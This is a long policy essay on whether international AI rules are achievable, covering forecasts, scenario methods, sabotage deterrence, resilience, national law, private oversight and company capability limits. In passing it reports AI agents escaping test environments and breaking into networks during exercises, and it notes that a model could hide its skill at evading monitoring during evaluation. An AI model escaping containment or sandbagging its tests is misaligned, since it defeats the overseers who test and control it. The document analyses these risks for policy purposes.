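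Some of the Atlantic Council's results look more hopeful. When it asked which subject would bring the greatest growth in international cooperation over the decade, 20% chose technology governance, just ahead of climate change at 19%. Only 4% chose nuclear nonproliferation. But respondents had to choose one subject, so the answers don't measure how much cooperation they expect. Someone who expected very little cooperation on anything could still have chosen technology.

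In the same survey, 58% of respondents expected AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at any task, by 2036. If they are right about both AGI and the UN, governments will face AI's greatest effects while the main worldwide institution is losing influence. That would be a reason to seek AI rules through smaller groups of countries, though the Atlantic Council didn't ask whether such groups could agree on them.

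Answers about the next decade can also change very quickly. In the previous year's Atlantic Council survey, 52% expected no country or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, compared with 78% this time. The share naming climate change as the main area of growing cooperation fell from 49% to 19% in two years. Different people may have answered each year, and the world did change, but swings this large suggest that many respondents were reacting to the past few months' news when asked about the next ten years.

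### What a forecast of an AI treaty would need

A forecast can be graded only if the event is defined strictly enough for everyone to agree later on whether it happened. AI agreements are unusually hard to define that strictly. For example, a question on whether the United States and China will "agree on AI" by the end of 2026 would probably resolve as yes because of the incident channel, but one on whether they will limit AI development by then would almost certainly resolve as no.

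When the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built the scenarios discussed earlier, it defined a "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" in terms a forecaster could use. The agreement must include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China. It must be binding and either ban AI models above some threshold or allow only designated international companies to develop them. Nothing governments had agreed by December 2026 comes close. CFG did not say how likely such an agreement was. A treaty could also meet the definition without having inspectors, so meeting it would not guarantee adequate rules.

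Forecasting sites and prediction markets collect probabilities on defined questions. In a market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 10 cents implies a chance of roughly 10%. Both have advantages over surveys because forecasters can lose money or reputation by being wrong and can change their estimates when news arrives.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a treaty a 5% chance by 2030 and another gives it 40%. Their scores are 0.0025 and 0.16 if there is no treaty, and about 0.90 and 0.36 if there is one. We can't tell from a single result which of them is the better forecaster, because a 5% event sometimes happens. We would need their forecasts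 on many similar questions, and there will never be many frontier AI treaties.

Forecasts are therefore more useful for the smaller steps. Within a year or two, people could check whether the incident channel has published its reporting rules, or whether a named country has ratified the European AI treaty. A forecaster with a good record on such questions would deserve more attention on the larger one, though success at short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts a decade ahead. Prediction markets are also weaker on distant events because traders have little reason to tie up money for ten years.

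### Why a detailed story feels likely

Suppose a scenario has five steps. A company builds a system that is very good at hacking, talks on limiting such systems fail, a criminal group steals the company's system, the group shuts down a power grid, and the victim retaliates against the wrong country. If each step has a 70% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Most readers would guess higher, because every step sounds likely and each seems to lead to the next.

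*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution think tank, applies this to AI scenarios for security planners. People tend to judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. An added detail can make a story more convincing but less probable. Adding a sixth 70% step to the example would lower the overall chance to 12%.

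The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in a good scenario they usually aren't. If the first step has a 70% chance, and each of the four later steps has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has a 46% chance. Many different scenarios may also lead to the same disaster. If five independent scenarios each had a 17% chance, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would come true. A planner can therefore doubt every detailed scenario and still take the general danger seriously.

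The fallacy affects the two parts of the warning differently. Adequate rules have to meet four conditions: coverage, membership, compliance and timing. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all four would be met only 24% of the time. Here the hopeful story is the one with many parts, because missing any one of them is enough for failure. The conditions are probably linked, since governments that trust each other enough to join might also accept inspectors, and this would raise the chance of success. But the arithmetic still gives some support to the experts' pessimism.

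The claim that missing rules will harm a country is more exposed to the fallacy. A story that leads from a failed conference to a war depends on several other things going wrong, and vivid writing can hide how many. The general claim requires only one of several routes to be real, so the right response is to check each link, such as whether a treaty would have stopped the theft in the example.

### The case against fictional futures

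Montgomery and Nelson describe other ways scenarios can mislead. Planners may judge all other scenarios by the first one they read, which psychologists call anchoring. Frightening stories can lead people to think only about how bad an outcome would be and not how likely it is. A few exotic scenarios can also draw attention away from a larger number of ordinary ones.

In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encourages a country to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes an accidental war more likely. Scenarios about AI could do similar harm. A government whose planners mostly imagine a rival's sudden AI attack may give its own systems more freedom to respond without human involvement, which would increase the risk of rapid escalation.

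Fiction can influence leaders directly. President Ronald Reagan asked about the security of American nuclear command systems after seeing *WarGames*, a film in which a computer nearly starts a nuclear war. President Bill Clinton increased spending on defence against biological attack after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel whose premise was biologically implausible. Both presidents may have been right to act, and checking a command system is sensible even if a film prompts it. But films and novels are a poor way to decide which dangers to spend money on.

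Montgomery and Nelson still want planners to use scenarios, but they recommend a "minimal rewrite" of the future that avoids heroic assumptions about technology or how well organisations will adopt it. This advice is reasonable for a slow-moving technology but can be too conservative for AI. A planner who applied it strictly in 2020 would probably have rejected a scenario in which a model broke into a well-secured company network for about $50, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in a British test in 2026.

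### The planners' reply

Scenario writers reply to their critics that they don't claim to predict the future. CFG says its scenarios are "not predictive", and Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness". CFG considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to concentrate on each possible future and the decisions that might lead to it.

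This approach has good precedents. Before the attacks of September 2001, American agencies had received warnings about the use of aircraft as weapons but thought such a plot very unlikely. In Dark Winter, an exercise held the same year, officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack. The exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that federal and state authorities would clash. Those weaknesses existed whether or not anyone released smallpox. A scenario in which AI talks collapse could be just as useful to a government that has no plan for that case.

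The reply works less well when a government has to choose between plans. If a ministry can pay for either treaty negotiators or better protection for hospital computers, it needs some idea of which future is likelier. It needs this less for the steps that RAND's players supported regardless of who was to blame, because those are worth taking in most futures. But supporters of a step that sacrifices a lot, such as halting AI development, eventually have to argue about probability.

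Readers also tend to treat scenarios as forecasts, regardless of any disclaimer in the introduction, and the way CFG chose its scenarios could mislead such readers. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations. It dropped those that its team thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For instance, it left out the possibility that anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. That is a fair choice for testing plans, but it makes the finished set look more dangerous than the full range of futures CFG considered possible.

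One of CFG's nine questions is whether there is a multilateral agreement, an axis that the Ottawa workshop left out. But the scenario projects are less independent than they look. The experts CFG consulted included Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, Jeff Alstott of RAND, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Ottawa scenarios. Consulting them probably improved the work. But if all these projects describe failed cooperation, it may be because their authors have been reading and correcting each other's drafts, so a reader should not count them as four independent sources.

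### How have earlier forecasts done?

Technology forecasts have erred in both directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He later called this forecast "complete gibberish". The US National Intelligence Council's 2021 report on 2040 treated AGI as too uncertain to date, but less than five years later most of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected it by 2036. Experts have also revised their dates quickly. AI researchers' median estimate moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

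Scenarios can become outdated quickly. CFG worked on its drafts from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to revise them to account for Donald Trump's re-election and the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of strong models. It acknowledges that even a month or two can substantially change the expected path of AI.

Economic forecasts have also been wrong, even though long records and agreed measures should make them easier. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund projected that in 2024 the American economy would grow by 1.6% and the Chinese by 5.5%. The actual figures were 2.8% and 5%. Bloomberg's economists once expected China's economy to overtake America's in the early 2030s, but in 2023 they moved the date to the mid-2040s. In the Atlantic Council survey, 58% of respondents still expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Two of the council's own specialists, Josh Lipsky and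 Jessie Yin, wrote that the experts were "very likely wrong". Because a majority of these foreign policy experts differed so much from the specialists about economic growth, their majority view on AI rules also deserves caution.

Forecasts about international institutions are harder to grade because they are usually worded loosely. The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 that countries might struggle to agree limits on AI and that smaller or regional groups might write many of the new rules. The nine-government supply pact and China's new AI organisation seem to support this forecast, but "may struggle" would also have fitted a world in which countries struggled and then signed a strong treaty. Kennedy's 1963 warning about the spread of nuclear weapons gave numbers and a date, so people could later see that it was too gloomy. In the Atlantic Council survey, 85% expect at least one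 more country or territory to get nuclear weapons by 2036, so readers will be able to check whether today's experts are also too gloomy.

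## Could countries be safe without worldwide rules?

If the experts who expect incoherent AI governance in 2035 are right, countries will have to protect themselves in other ways, as they have before. In the Second World War, fear of retaliation did more than the 1925 ban on poison gas to keep it off the battlefield. Good security practice would also have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted hacking that British officials saw in autumn 2026. The lack of a treaty is a threat in itself only if such substitutes leave a serious gap in protection. The main substitutes are threats of sabotage, national resilience, national and regional law, private oversight, and limits that companies agree among themselves.

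### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power watches its rivals' AI projects and disrupts any that seems close to superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Every government expects this, so none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

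The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why that logic doesn't carry over to AGI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

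Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 910 to justify a strike when π is 10%, but only about 12 when π is 90%. Nuclear deterrence works because π is small. In the model's AGI race, the winner's dominance leaves the loser unable to retaliate, so nothing deters the leader.

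Under MAIM, states avoid this problem by acting before anyone wins. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation, so it can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. They also think it is feasible today, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and a determined state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

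The threat needs no treaty and very little trust. It is meant to prevent one route to harm, in which a single state gains a decisive advantage, and it could also stop a reckless government from building a system that nobody can control. It does nothing to stop criminals who download a hacking model, and it could make military escalation more likely.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a government that stops its project loses roughly what sabotage would take from it. Suppose success is worth 100 points and sabotage would work 90% of the time. Racing is then worth 10 points on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the government races. Stopping would become the better choice only if sabotage did more than about 11 points of harm beyond the loss of the project, such as wasted investment or damage to ordinary AI services. Hendrycks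 and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that won't stop, because protecting a project from sabotage is expensive and slows it down.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to see the project and damage it. Nobody knows how wide that range is, and it narrows whenever a company improves its security after a break-in.

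Governments would also have to agree on what provokes an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to draw the red line earlier, when a project still looks like normal research.

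In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters found them hard to define. One researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on AI that improves itself might cover a routine program that makes computer code run faster.

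Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A national blackout is also obvious to everyone, while a recursion would happen inside a data centre, where a foreign spy could easily mistake ordinary research for it.

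Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to discuss red lines and agree on a ladder of responses, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They describe deterrence as partly a way to reach an agreement, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

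### Resilience

Countries could also prepare to survive whatever rivals do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it.

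Arguments that countries could be safe without worldwide rules draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The best known is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's AI breakthrough would have less reason to panic or start a preventive war.

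Of all the substitutes for worldwide rules, resilience depends least on rivals' cooperation. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer even if rivals race, cheat or refuse to talk. Resilience works best against hacking, and it also reduces the fear behind some military escalation. However, rivals have to recognise the preparations as defensive, which is hard when the technology is dual-use. Mazarr partly addresses this by combining resilience with restraint and assurance on both sides.

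Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, adds that resilience can be a competitive advantage. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal cost of using the technology, and suggests that a country which handles them slightly better could build a decisive lead over time. Suppose AI adds 3% a year to the output of two countries, but accidents reduce that growth by one percentage point in one country and half a point in the other. After 20 years, the more resilient country would be about 10% ahead. If Jackson is right, some precautions leave a country better off even when no rival adopts them, whereas in the usual model of a race they only slow it down.

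Countries can be safe without worldwide rules only if the harm from each country's accidents stays within its borders. But an accident in one country can reach another, as when one of OpenAI's models entered a system for Australian health insurance statistics during an exercise. The damage also has to be small enough to recover from. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up in biology, because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. Resilience is also little use against a superintelligence that can find weaknesses in the defences faster than people can repair them.

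### National and regional law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models...* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. American companies that want European customers have to comply, so the EU can influence their conduct without an agreement with the United States.

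The summer's break-ins may be the first serious test of these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption prevents the Commission from investigating experiments like those behind the break-ins. If they are right, the EU could inspect a model on sale in Paris but not the experiment in California that let it escape.

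The United States has relied on less formal powers. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these arrangements as licensing in practice, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

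The American case shows that a worried government can act within days, but it may also show how rivalry weakens national rules. The block on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* says the government lifted it because it feared losing its narrow lead over China, though officials may simply have been satisfied with the models' safeguards. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, according to The Information. Secret tests can't reassure other countries, even if they protect Americans.

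National law works well against careless testing and against companies that cut safety work to beat domestic competitors. It is much weaker against foreign developers who don't need to sell in the country, or who publish models for anyone to download. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it can do little about escalation between armies. National law is therefore a good substitute for worldwide rules as long as the most dangerous developers are in the country or want to sell there.

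The EU's AI law is itself a binding agreement among 27 states, so it is weak evidence that international rules are unnecessary. It shows that a group of countries can regulate AI without waiting for everyone else, but EU members share courts and decades of cooperation, unlike the United States and China.

### Private oversight

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects traditional regulators to be too slow for AI and proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could volunteer to be examined by one of these bodies. If it met the standards, it would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misused its models.

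A company's choice would depend on how much it expected to lose in those lawsuits. If certification costs $500 million, a company that expects to lose $2 billion in court without it will join, but one that expects to lose only $200 million won't.

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and some earlier legal thresholds didn't cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability late in training. An examiner of the whole company would also see models it uses internally and never sells. Ball doesn't expect to control all AI development and aims only for "a modicum of order".

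This could reduce misuse and encourage better safety work. But developers might choose the most lenient examiner, which would tempt examiners to relax their standards. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a voluntary system still lets the most reckless company stay out. The reward has little value to a Chinese developer with no American customers, or to a military laboratory that nobody can sue, so private oversight can't replace an agreement for them.

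### Limits agreed among companies

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers limit themselves using a shared measure of progress. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

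The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the model always gives the correct next word a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, and if it always gives 50%, its perplexity is 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

The limit on computation in MIRI's draft treaty would become looser as training grew more efficient, because the same amount of computation would produce a more capable model. A limit on perplexity would take that efficiency into account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluator METR who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

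Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined capability score.

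| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, developers would work harder on the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic's reply raises another problem, which is that developers could spend a pause finding better ways to train.

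Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people care about, but they are harder to measure. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring might hide that skill during the test.

The proposal is still far from adequate rules. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Outside examiners could do some of the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give several independent organisations the kind of access its own risk staff have.

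Agreed limits would mainly reduce the pressure to cut safety work, and OpenAI's recent experience suggests that this pressure is real. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because an agent escaped from a test environment in September. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Members of an agreement would share that disadvantage, but any developer outside it would gain an advantage, and some Chinese developers are only months behind. Companies would also need their governments' help, because Ball warns that even sharing safety information with competitors could break antitrust law. OpenAI doesn't treat company limits as a full substitute for international rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, asks for national and international standards that fit together, including common rules for reporting incidents.

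### How much agreement is still necessary?

| Substitute | Works best against | Weak against | What governments would still have to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | A large, visible bid for dominance | Criminals, hidden projects | An understanding of what provokes an attack |
| Resilience | Hacking, surprise by a rival's new weapons | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Very little |
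| National and regional law | Careless tests, domestic racing | Foreign developers and armies | Common definitions, if cases cross borders |
| Private oversight | Misuse, poor safety practice | Companies that refuse to join | Nothing at first |
| Company limits | Racing among members | Developers outside the agreement | Permission, and some restraint by their own AI programmes |

Countries can start on all five without a worldwide treaty, and they may never need one for ordinary hacking. The case for doing without one is weaker for dangers that depend on a rival's choices. A red line that two governments both understand is already a norm, even if unwritten, so a government that relies on sabotage to keep itself safe still relies on shared rules.

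### Could rivalry make the world safer?

African Futures and Innovation, a South African research programme, welcomes the near equality of the United States and China in AI. It puts the gap at seven months, or 2.7% in model performance. It argues that a country used nuclear weapons only when no other country had them, and that the superpowers agreed to control these weapons after becoming equals. Rivalry could also prevent the Hyperpower scenario from the Ottawa workshop, because a faction with the best AI in one country would still face a strong opponent abroad. OpenAI similarly argues that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power.

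During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so equality can't have been what restrained Washington. But the Soviet Union had enough weapons to do terrible damage. On that evidence, a country that is behind in AI can still be safe if it keeps some other way to hurt an attacker, as James Fearon argues about nuclear weapons.

Rivalry between near-equals might protect countries from domination but expose them to accidents. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is level with its rival takes no precautions. The research programme treats equality as a way to make an agreement possible, not as a substitute for one, and warns that effective rules may come only after a major AI crisis.

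### When bad rules are worse than none

Some agreements could leave a country less safe. A treaty that froze AI development today could entrench the American lead, and one that prevented countries other than the United States and China from acquiring AGI could entrench the lead of both. In the survey of foreign policy experts, 43% expected a binding treaty to concentrate AI capability in fewer hands. A country that would become permanently dependent on Washington or Beijing under a treaty may reasonably prefer not to have one.

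Rules can also handicap those who obey them. If ten countries stop work and one secretly continues, that country may become the only one developing the most advanced AI. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a government may sign a ban and use it to gain an advantage. Premature limits could also delay useful work, including defensive tools, a drawback that some of the researchers interviewed about red lines mentioned.

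False assurance may be the most serious problem, because it can do harm even if nobody gains from it. Suppose a treaty reduces the threat by 30%, but a government that trusts it neglects its defences until its vulnerability doubles. Under the FAS formula for risk, the country's risk is then 40% higher than before the treaty (0.7 × 2 = 1.4).

These are good arguments against a treaty that has no inspections or offers nothing to countries that are behind. They are weaker against rules that would pass the test of adequacy, since breaches of those rules would be detectable or would leave the country responsible worse off. They also don't apply to agreements such as an incident channel between two governments, which both can use without giving up any capability or cutting their defences.

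### The reply from supporters of a binding agreement

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare four paths and think most of these substitutes for worldwide rules would leave an unacceptable risk of human extinction. They want governments to build and eventually use an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop dangerous AI development everywhere.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
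|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, roughly as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements of a halt that works, and a halt with secret violations would deserve worse scores. They accept that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits and might have to last decades. They don't rate it as low-risk on the last danger, which fits the worry that a body strong enough to stop AI everywhere could abuse its power.

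The argument is that an uncontrolled superintelligence, unlike other dangers, would harm every country if any one country built it, including countries with excellent laws and well-defended hospitals. Suppose six countries could each build one, and each has a 5% chance of doing so by accident in the next decade. The chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. If one of those countries made its own developers perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to about 23%.

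The same arithmetic can support an agreement among fewer countries. If the United States and China each had a 10% chance of causing the disaster and the other four countries 1% each, the total would be about 22%. Perfect safety in the United States and China alone would lower it to about 4%. An agreement that bound only the most dangerous developers would then remove most of the risk, at least until cheaper AI let more countries catch up.

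Supporters of deterrence reply that rivals won't accept a halt unless there is a way to detect and stop violations. But the two camps' positions overlap. MIRI's draft treaty allows its members to sabotage or bomb a violator's hardware as a last resort, while Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to make sabotage more predictable. Barnett and Scher are themselves interested in how mutual threats might lead to a verified agreement. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether governments should threaten first and negotiate later, and who decides that someone has broken a limit.

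People who expect AI to remain a normal technology have little reason to accept the dangers of either approach. If AI spreads slowly and people can correct its mistakes, resilience and domestic law may be enough. If superintelligence is near and nobody can control it, no purely national measure is enough, because none stops a foreign developer. Barnett and Scher argue that even sceptics should want an Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats. A government can begin with the developers on its own territory, as the United States did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but stopping every company's training at once would be much harder.
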